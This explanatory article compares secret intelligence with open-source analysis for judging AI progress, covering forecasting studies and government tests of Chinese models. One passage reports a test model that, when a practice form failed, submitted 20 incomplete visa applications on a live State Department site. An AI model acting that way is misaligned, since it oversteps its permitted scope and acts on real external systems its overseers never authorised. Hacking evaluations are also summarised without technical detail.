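# Secret intelligence and open-source analysis in assessing AI progress and risk

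## What counts as secret, public and private evidence about AI

Assessing an AI programme means finding out how capable its models are, how much computing power it has, what its owners are hiding and what its leaders intend to do next. Governments want such assessments of their rivals and, increasingly, of companies on their own soil. Much of the evidence is public, such as research papers, released models, test scores, job advertisements, customs records and satellite images. Intelligence agencies can add information that a programme's owners hide. People disagree about how useful this secret information is and for which questions, and most of the published argument concerns American agencies and their view of China.

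### What an intelligence agency does

An intelligence agency answers questions for people who make decisions. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, together called the intelligence community (IC). The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) are the best known. The public guide *How the IC Works* divides the IC's work into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

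Suppose a presidential adviser asks whether a certain Chinese company could match the best American models within a year. In planning, officials break that into narrower questions, such as how many chips the company has and who works there, and check what the agencies already know. Collectors then look for whatever is missing. They bring back raw intelligence, which is material that nobody has yet examined properly. Some of it needs processing before an analyst can use it, such as a broadcast that has to be translated or a message that has to be decoded. Analysts compare and judge the material, then write an assessment, often with alternative scenarios. This assessment is the finished intelligence, and it goes to the adviser, who may ask another question. Evaluation for bias, accuracy and timeliness continues throughout. In practice the process is less orderly, since an analyst who spots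 a gap will send collectors out again long before the adviser receives anything.

The adviser ultimately receives a judgment, which can be wrong. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, advises decision-makers to ask how confident the analysts are and whether any evidence points the other way.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 organisations, sorts collection by method. The list in ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* has six entries, here with the sort of thing each might yield about an AI programme:

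- Human intelligence comes from people, including recruited agents and defectors: an engineer describes a laboratory's next model.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals: two executives discuss a chip purchase by phone.
- Imagery intelligence comes from photographs, radar and other pictures: a satellite passes over a half-built data centre.
- Geospatial intelligence combines pictures with maps and other data about places: the same building, with its power lines and its distance from a substation.
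- Measurement and signature intelligence comes from the physical traces of an object or event: the heat that a cooling plant gives off.
- Open-source intelligence comes from published or purchasable material: a company's job advertisements.

The first five methods, like the sixth, can be used openly. ODNI notes that most human intelligence is collected overtly, mainly by debriefers and military attachés. Anyone with the money can buy satellite pictures. Clandestine collection means gathering information without its owner's knowledge, through agents, intercepted communications or covert technical means.

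### Open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence, or OSINT, is analysis based on information that anyone may lawfully obtain, whether free, like a free newspaper, or paid, like a subscription database of shipping records. The official American definition, in ODNI's *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026*, also refers to "publicly or commercially available information", but adds that the work must address a specific intelligence priority, requirement or gap. Under that definition, Chinese technical journals become OSINT only when someone uses them to answer an intelligence question.

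US agencies have done open-source analysis for longer than the CIA has existed, but the terminology still confuses them. In *Debating Open Source* (2024), Amelia Favere, an open-source specialist at the CIA, quotes an advocate of the discipline who has attended dozens of meetings on the subject. The advocate says that in almost every one, just as the discussion turns to hard issues, someone with decades in government asks what open source is.

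AI adds to the confusion over the term "open source", because the field uses it differently from intelligence analysts. Open-source software is software whose makers publish the code under a licence that lets others use, change and redistribute it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) anyone can download and run, though its maker may keep the training data and methods private. Neither is by definition connected to open-source intelligence (OSINT). An OSINT analyst may well download and test an open-weight model, but may also study a closed one by paying for access.

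The word "lawfully" makes some evidence hard to classify. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the agents responsible for the August 2020 poisoning of the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, and CSIS presents this as a triumph of open-source work. But the investigators relied partly on leaked telephone records, which a strict reading of the definition would exclude. A leaked internal memo from an AI company raises the same problem, because everybody can read it once it is on the internet, whether or not anybody had the right to put it there.

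### Public, classified and proprietary evidence

Companies hold more hidden information about AI than anyone else, including governments. People often overlook this because they divide information into what is public and what governments keep secret.

Public evidence is anything that anyone may read, buy or test. In late October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, filed a Form S-1, the registration document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. An S-1 contains the company's financial accounts and a long list of risks to its business, and analysts in Beijing and Washington can both read it.

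Classified information is information that a government restricts by law to people with a security clearance. A classified report can still be mistaken, stale or mostly copied from the press. One example of classified information about AI is the testing under a June 2026 White House executive order on frontier models, which are among the most capable models in existence at the time. The order asks developers of "covered frontier models" to give government agencies early access, which Breaking Defense (2026) says lasts for 30 days before release. The NSA decides which models are covered, and according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*, it does so with classified tests of national security and cyber risk. An outsider may therefore be able to use a model the NSA examined, once it is on sale, without knowing what the tests were or what result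 would have brought the model under the order.

Proprietary information is information that a company keeps to itself, neither public nor classified. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts an example that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, the company had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. The forms had arrived on a government website, but Anthropic was the one that could explain what had sent them and why, and the public learned of the episode because the company chose to disclose it.

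That fact is more useful for judging AI risk than most of what a spy could photograph, and no state was hiding it. Many important unknowns are of this type, including how an unreleased model scores, what it did in testing, and how far a company already relies on AI to build its next AI. The last of these bears directly on how fast AI might progress. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants to make companies disclose it. The proposal would be pointless if the US government already had this information.

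American agencies also cannot freely spy on American companies to fill the gap. US law restricts what they may collect about "US persons", which include American firms as well as citizens. Jeffrey Stoff, a former CIA officer whose argument Favere summarises, complains that this keeps the agencies from large amounts of data that private buyers can purchase freely. The government therefore has to ask American companies for proprietary information or pass a law that compels its release. It has little power to demand files from a Chinese company, but collecting them covertly is an ordinary task for US intelligence services.

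The labels "secret", "public" and "private" describe who, if anyone, is restricting a piece of information, so the same fact can have a different label at different times or places. For example, a test score may be private to a company in Beijing, become secret in Washington when the NSA intercepts it and puts it in a classified report, and become public a month later when the company releases the model and announces the result.

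### Secrets and mysteries

Analysts also distinguish secrets from mysteries. A secret is a fact that someone knows and hides, and an agency can obtain it through an agent or an intercept. A mystery is something that nobody yet knows, such as a decision that a leader has not yet made, so agencies can only collect clues and estimate the answer.

CSIS applies the idea to subjects such as public health, migration and economic shocks, where it expects agencies to face fewer secrets and more mysteries. AI has plenty of both. The number of chips in a company's data centre is a secret, because the company keeps an inventory. What a model will be able to do after the next, larger round of training is at least partly a mystery, even to the engineers who start the run. The visa applications were a mystery in April 2026, when even the best-placed agent inside Anthropic could not have reported that a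 test model would go looking for the real form. They became a company secret when the staff found out, and remained one until the staff told somebody.

The distinction between secrets and mysteries affects what one can fairly expect of clandestine collection. If the officials concerned have not yet decided, a question such as "will this government restrict its most capable models next year?" is a mystery rather than a secret. Stolen minutes of their meetings would still help, as evidence of which way they were leaning.

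### Why computing power matters

A large part of any assessment of AI comes down to counting computer chips. A modern AI model consists of a huge set of parameters, and training adjusts them over and over until the model predicts its training data well. For language models a common rule of thumb gives the amount of arithmetic this takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that lower rate, training would take about 475 years on one H100 and about 17 days on 10,000.

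More computing power lets a developer train bigger models on more data, run more experiments and serve more customers, and developers have found that scaling up training improves models in a fairly regular way. Better algorithms or data get more out of the same hardware, so two laboratories with equal numbers of chips can end up with quite unequal models. But chips are much easier to look for than an algorithm, which a person can keep in memory. Chips are made by a few companies, shipped across borders and housed in buildings that need a great deal of electricity.

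Because chips differ, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Nvidia's older A100 performs about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little under a third of the H100's rate in the same kind of arithmetic, so 10,000 A100s count as just over 3,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because it usually uses peak speed and ignores memory and the connections between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster works.

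### Why the question arises now

Governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes of the twentieth century and restricted the designs, materials and test results by law, so foreign analysts had comparatively little to read. Companies do most of the work on AI, and they publish papers, sell access to their models, advertise for staff and seek investors. Open-source analysts therefore have a far better starting position on AI than they had on nuclear weapons. CSIS argues more broadly that true secrets have become "far rarer", though it maintains that open-source intelligence cannot fully replace clandestine collection. Its examples are mostly wars and spy operations, in which phones, cameras and commercial satellites record the movements of people and vehicles. Its claim about secrets probably holds less well for an unreleased model on a company's own servers, which leaves much less evidence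 for outsiders to find.

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community as director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that its stated job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other leaders named that day come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office.

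The country's top intelligence official leads the task force, but it has spent its first two months mainly on American companies rather than on finding out what China is building. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted its charter, which started a 120-day window for working out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the advisers' report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.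 The intelligence chief is therefore asking companies to hand over proprietary information largely on trust.

The window closes around 12 February 2027, and by 6 December 2026 no final report had appeared. The most recent step was a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These pledges remain voluntary, and, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

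## Deciding whether a question needs secret information

An intelligence agency can recruit and translate only a limited number of agents and intercepts, respectively, so its work on AI takes resources from other subjects. Before assigning collectors to a question, officials can ask whether the answer is a secret or a mystery, how many people can observe it, how good the public estimate already is, and whether a better answer would change a decision.

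The presidential adviser's question, whether a Chinese company could match the best American models within a year, mixes secrets, such as the company's chip count, with mysteries, such as how good its next model will be. Somebody has to separate these parts first. Otherwise, an agency could spend two years recruiting an engineer and then ask for something the engineer doesn't know either. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, recommends this kind of splitting. According to Kokotajlo's (2019) summary in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Tetlock also tells forecasters to leave alone any question that a rule of thumb can answer and any on which no method beats chance.

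As a rough guide, the more people who can observe a remaining secret, the more of it has already reached the public. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US agencies, once checked more than 30,000 public data streams to see which helped predict elections, disease outbreaks and unrest. Jason Matheny, its director at the time, told Levi Maxey of The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that one of the earliest signs of an outbreak was people cancelling dinner reservations. Thousands of sick people had each left a small trace, and no government could have hidden them all. In AI, anyone can test a model that is on sale, and everyone in a town can see a large data centre being built there. Perhaps a few hundred employees see the test scores of an unreleased model, and perhaps a dozen officials see a draft decree. Secret collection is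 more valuable when there are fewer observers, but it is also harder, because the agency has to reach one of those few people or their phones.

The public estimate may already be good enough, and scoring past forecasts against outcomes can show whether it is. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.64. Where nobody has scored the forecasts, it is still sensible to start by searching public sources. Matheny compared this to looking at Wikipedia before going to the trouble of getting a book, and added that open sources help agencies aim their secret collection. LinkedIn profiles, for instance, can show whom to target.

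Finally, somebody has to need the answer to make a decision. If an official would keep the same export controls whether the company had 50,000 chips or 80,000, knowing the number would not help that official, even if it is well hidden.

### Forecasters with and without security clearances

IARPA tested how much access to classified information improves forecasts in its Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2010 to 2015. People without clearances answered the same questions about world events as people who had them. Matheny told Maxey that the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant for most events, but that it was for a smaller set, where classified information seemed to make a big difference.

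Matheny attributed the pattern to how widely the relevant information spreads. Elections, economic events, epidemics, and science and technology have many participants and observers, and forecasts on these subjects based on unclassified information were highly accurate when combined well. Classified information helped with weapons tests and with leadership decisions in countries that control information tightly, although agencies with secret access have misread leaders' intentions too. Matheny gave no figures for the individual subjects. A test with only a few questions on each could easily miss a modest advantage, so a result that was not significant doesn't show that classified information gave no advantage.

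AI raises both kinds of question that Matheny distinguishes. A government's decision to restrict its best models is a leadership decision, while the general progress of the field is science and technology. Matheny named machine learning and semiconductors as areas with so many papers and patents that an analyst would struggle to learn as much from classified sources. He said this around November 2017, judging by The Cipher Brief's *Open Source Information*, which quotes the undated interview as recent and mentions a European consultation launched on 13 November. At that time the leading laboratories still published much of what they did, but OpenAI's 2023 report on its GPT-4 model gave neither the model's size nor the computing power used to train it. Matheny's claim therefore now applies better to the direction of the whole field than to what one company has on its servers.

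The same interview includes researchers' much-repeated finding that open-source intelligence cost the agencies less than a tenth as much as classified intelligence for each citation in their finished products, including the president's daily brief. Citations are a poor measure of value, since a newspaper article that fills in the background counts as much as an intercept that settles the question. The figure also presumably leaves out what journalists, companies and scholars spent producing the material, and Matheny thought this outside effort probably dwarfs the agencies' whole budget.

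The former Open Source Center director goes further and calls it a "stubborn" myth that open-source work is cheap. In 1950 the work took newspaper subscriptions, short-wave radios and typewriters, but it now takes data science, expensive software and near-native speakers of the language. Even so, with a tenfold gap in cost, open-source work could be much more expensive than estimated and still be cheaper than secret collection, which supports Matheny's advice to try public sources first.

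### The 2013–14 comparison

The best-known numbers come from a study in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and colleagues compared two groups of forecasters on the same 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014.

One group was made up of analysts with security clearances, who used the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on the agencies' classified network. People in a prediction market trade options that pay out if an event happens (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). If an option that pays one dollar sells for 60 cents, the traders collectively estimate the chance at roughly 60 per cent. The analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

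The other group was the Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers online and mostly asked them for probabilities directly. The project won IARPA's ACE tournament. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that its best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts.

Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's best method had a Brier score 34.7 per cent lower, and so more accurate, than that of the analysts' market. Many people took this as proof that amateurs reading newspapers forecast better than intelligence analysts. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius had already made a similar claim on 1 November 2013, when he wrote that the top outside forecasters did about 30 per cent better than the average analyst who could read intercepts. Fewer than a fifth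 of the 139 questions had closed by then. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, do not know what data Ignatius had seen.

The 34.7 per cent figure is weak evidence about the value of secret information, because the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The project's "all surveys logit" method took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers and gave more weight to volunteers with good records and relevant expertise. It then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100 per cent. In the analysts' market, a price changed only when somebody traded, and there was little trading.

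The choice of method matters a good deal. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), Matheny describes a human judgment as the sum of the truth, random error and systematic bias. Averaging many judgments cancels much of the random error. If 100 people make independent errors of similar size, the random error in their average is typically a tenth of one person's.

The closest to a like-for-like comparison is between the analysts' market and a market that the project ran for its own volunteers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the evidence and found that these two markets had performed about equally well. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. This fits Tetlock's own account, as quoted by Kokotajlo, which puts the project's lead over the analysts' market at 25 or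 30 per cent, about the same lead that its "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent of volunteers, had over the project's public market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, which makes it look better than it was, though they replied that several other methods came within 2 per cent.

The study also did not compare individuals. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say they have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst. Tim Oliver, a reader, pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers, only a fraction of whom were superforecasters. The analysts could choose which questions to answer, and they may not have been working on their own subjects. Another reader of the review by technicalities and colleagues wondered whether a specialist on the Horn of Africa had been forecasting the price of the rouble.

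For someone assessing AI, the choice of questions is the biggest limitation. The tournament mostly asked about events between a month and a year away, and the organisers needed a public outcome to score the volunteers. The classified market worked in much the same way. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), a study of that market, quotes a typical rule under which BBC News, Reuters or The Economist would normally settle the outcome. Such questions are largely mysteries. A spy has the clearest advantage on questions like how many chips a company has hidden in a warehouse, but one like that is very unlikely to have been included, because nobody could have announced the right answer.

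In Stastny and Lehner's own study, accuracy varied even though everybody had a clearance. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports into questions for the market. Because the reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", five experienced analysts estimated the probability that each passage seemed to imply. On a scale from 0 to 1, the market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to the truth than the reports'. The market's Brier score was 0.188 and the reports' was 0.252, so the market's error was about a quarter lower. This gap is nearly as large as Goldstein's, and a lack of clearances cannot explain it.

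In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) doubts that the market beat the reports. The five readers had made their own forecasts before opening the reports, and the probabilities they then attributed to the reports correlated with their own at 0.52. Readers who forecast badly also made the reports look inaccurate. The five readers' first forecasts, made alone, scored 0.194, almost the same as the market.

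In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two forecasts of the same event will correlate even if neither influenced the other. For example, your own guesses of Toronto's monthly temperatures will match a weather site's forecast fairly well, because both have hot summers and cold winters. To allow for this, they compared each reader's interpretation of the reports with the other readers' personal views, and estimated that a reader's own opinion accounted for roughly 12 per cent of the variation. They added that they had set out to measure the reports as readers understand them, so a reader's bias would help explain why the reports did poorly.

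Mandel wants the agencies to run controlled trials in which analysts answer the same questions by different methods. A trial to measure the value of secret information would instead have to keep the forecasters' method and skill the same and let only half of them see classified reports.

### When a secret report can change a decision

The value of a secret source depends on what the public evidence already shows. Suppose, for example, that an official must decide whether to act on the suspicion that a rival has built a hidden AI facility in a certain province. An agency has an agent in the local power company, who has a 60 per cent chance of reporting the facility if it exists and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one by mistake if it doesn't. The official will act if the probability that the facility exists is above 50 per cent.

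Say that public evidence puts the chance at 10 per cent, and imagine 1,000 such cases. In 100 of them the facility exists, and the agent reports 60. In the other 900 it doesn't, and the agent wrongly reports 45. Of the 105 reports, 60 are correct, so a report raises the probability to about 57 per cent. The agent stays silent in 895 cases, of which 40 do have a facility, so silence lowers it to about 4 per cent. The general rule for a report, with p as the public estimate, is:

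probability after a report = 0.60 × p / (0.60 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

The calculation for silence uses 0.40 and 0.95 instead of 0.60 and 0.05. The table also includes a second case, in which public evidence has already put the chance at 95 per cent.

| Public estimate | After a report | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 57% | about 4% |
| 95% | about 99.6% | about 89% |

If the public estimate is 10 per cent, the official would do nothing without a report from the agent, and a report changes that. If the estimate is 95 per cent, the official acts whatever the agent sends, so the agent doesn't help with this decision, though it is just as reliable. With this agent and this threshold, the agent's answer can change the decision only if the public estimate is between about 8 and 70 per cent.

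Suppose a needless action and a missed facility each cost $100 million. At a public estimate of 10 per cent, doing nothing costs $10 million on average. Following the agent costs $8.5 million, of which $4 million comes from missed facilities and $4.5 million from false alarms. The agent is therefore worth $1.5 million, which may not cover the cost of running one. The same agent is worth $27.5 million at a public estimate of 50 per cent, and is worth nothing at 95 per cent.

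A different threshold can reverse the result. An official who wanted to sabotage the building might insist on being 90 per cent sure. A report that raises the estimate from 10 to 57 per cent would not change the decision, but silence that lowers it from 95 to 89 per cent would lead the official to cancel the operation.

The calculation also depends on knowing how often the agent is wrong. Tetlock, in Kokotajlo's summary, advises comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Here the ratio is 60 to 5, or 12 to 1. If the agent raised false alarms 30 per cent of the time, the ratio would be only 2 to 1, and a report would lift the estimate from 10 per cent to 18. Officials can easily overrate a source, not least because people tend to trust information more when it is labelled secret.

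In practice, officials often do not use probabilities at all. The analysts' prediction market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, yet one of Samotin and colleagues' interviewees estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. Of the 25 national security professionals they interviewed, 60 per cent blamed bureaucratic politics for this neglect, 56 per cent blamed a lack of interest in probability estimates, and 48 per cent thought people didn't know how accurate such forecasts could be. All 25 had first-hand knowledge of the forecasting projects, so their views may not represent the agencies as a whole. IARPA decided that running a finished system fell outside its research role, no other office took over the market permanently, and the market's funding ended in 2020.

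Other countries have continued this kind of forecasting. Matheny told Statecraft in 2023 that British intelligence had a similar platform called Cosmic Bazaar, inspired by the American effort, and that working analysts loved it. A July 2026 column in Jewish World Review described Glimt, a forecasting poll that the Swedish Defence Research Agency runs with the Ukrainian government. About 20,000 volunteers around the world take part. Their forecasts go straight to Ukraine's intelligence services, whose officers can compare them with secret information that the volunteers never see.

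## Testing AI models that anyone can obtain

To answer the presidential adviser's question about a Chinese company, an analyst first has to find out how good the company's current models are. If the company has released them, the analyst can do this without spying: download them or pay for access, then test them on the same tasks as rival American models.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests publicly available AI models for the US government. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work, as do private groups such as Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

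### Setting up a fair test

On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. CAISI then repeated two tests whose results Z.ai had published and got the same scores, which suggests it had set the model up properly.

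Running the weights yourself also keeps your test questions from the developer. With a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, every question goes to somebody else's server, and a developer that logs the questions could train its next model on them.

The tasks should be unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. CAISI wrote an unpublished test called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a small software tool in another programming language. Hidden checks then show whether the new version works.

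Testers also need to put equal effort into each model they compare. CAISI gave all the models the same agent software, which lets a model use tools and work through many steps, and the same limit on how much text they could read and write. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that a refusal wouldn't be mistaken for a failure. An analyst who can use only the public versions would probably underestimate those models' hacking ability.

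### Turning scores into months

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, a method from the testing of people. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty, so a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds half the time.

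Officials usually want to know the lag in months instead. Epoch AI's scores are convenient for calculating it because its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI combines them because a single test usually becomes too easy within one to three years.

Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7. The first American model in its table to pass that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4 and came out on 18 November 2025, 210 days (about 6.9 months) before GLM-5.2. This gap slightly understates the lag, since Gemini 3 Pro scored higher. Counting from the release of the previous American record-holder, GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 and came out on 7 October, gives 8.3 months and overstates the lag.

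An analyst known as scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to avoid the problem by comparing smooth trend lines. A simple version uses the pace of the American frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024:

lag in months = 12 × (best US score − Chinese score) / US points gained per year

When GLM-5.2 appeared, the best American score was GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. The gap was 8.6 points, so the lag comes to about 7.4 months.

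All three answers are less certain than they look. Epoch's margin of error for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7, and matching the two ends to American models gives lags of about ten months and under two months. That range of lags is probably too wide, because the margins of the other leading models stretch upwards similarly, so much of the error would move all the scores together without changing the gaps between them.

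The table also includes a better Chinese model than GLM-5.2. Qwen3.7-Max, which is sold but can't be downloaded, had scored 153.2 a month earlier, six months after Gemini 3 Pro. An analyst who tests only downloadable models can miss the strongest model on sale.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers models only up to December 2025, but the lags for GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max suggest that little had changed by mid-2026.

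CAISI's figures are close to Epoch's, which is reassuring because the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, has an interest in the results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in a statement from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, that "American AI dominates". For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results. But Epoch and CAISI use some of the same public tests, so they could share some mistakes.

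DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro only about two months behind, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report, and V4 Pro did worse on several that the company left out. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that scores reported by developers were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese developers.

The biggest disagreement concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, found that it scored about the same on a general index of nine tests as American models less than three months old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the lead of six to 12 months that American officials had relied on might be gone.

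A week after the release, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 was far behind at hacking. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models were able to use 20 of the flaws on average to run code of their choosing, while K3 could not do this with any of them.

These results are compatible, because K3 is much better at some things than at others. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a ranking of web-page design, where people vote for the result they prefer, but solved only about 39 per cent of the hardest problems in Epoch's mathematics test. A single ability score is based on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for every model. K3 doesn't fit that assumption, so its lag depends on which tasks go into the average. An official worried about cyberattacks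 should look at the hacking results and ignore the general index.

| Chinese model | Whose scores | Comparable US models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Epoch AI | GPT-5 | about 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2, hacking only | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
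| GLM-5.2 | Epoch AI | Gemini 3 Pro | about 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | under 3 |

UK AISI's separate hacking tests also suggest that open models lag closed ones by less in hacking than they do overall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

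The measured lag can depend as much on how it is defined as on the tasks used. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take seven months. But the American frontier had recently moved faster, from 150.5 in October 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 20 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes just under five months.

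News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Stanford University's annual AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, as The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. SPAR Research got figures from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, depending on the method it used. GLM-5.2 is only about 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, but the American frontier took about five months to cover that distance.

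### Errors and how to spot them

A model that saw the test questions in training will do better on old public tests than on new private ones. Scores also drop when the private test is harder, so a drop is suspicious only if it is bigger than that of other models with similar public scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 44 per cent on PortBench, a private test. PortBench is harder, and in the same evaluation GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, fell by a similar amount, from 73 per cent to 41. This comparison fails if all the models saw the public questions.

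Chinese models do not always do worse on private questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on a fully private set of office tasks, Kimi K3 scored 1,543 points, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 1,574.

Weak prompting makes a model look worse than it is. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence level. The usual sign of this error is that the tester cannot reproduce the developer's results. Developers can also test rivals' models under different conditions from their own. The comparison table in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists Claude Fable 5 "w/ fallback", so a different model may have answered some of the questions.

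The version an analyst downloads may not be the one the developer uses. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. CAISI tested the compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seems to serve that one to customers. An analyst can check for differences by putting the same questions to the downloaded model and to the company's paid service. CAISI did not use Z.ai's service, and warned that results there might differ, especially on security and safeguards. Comparing the two would not reveal a stronger model that the company has not released.

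A score can also hide how unreliable a model is. UK AISI / CAISI had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had managed six and seven. K3 can therefore do it, but reporting only the best attempt would make the models look equal. If K3's real success rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success is consistent with anything from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

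How much this matters depends on what happens when an attempt fails. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attacker could try again. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert somebody.

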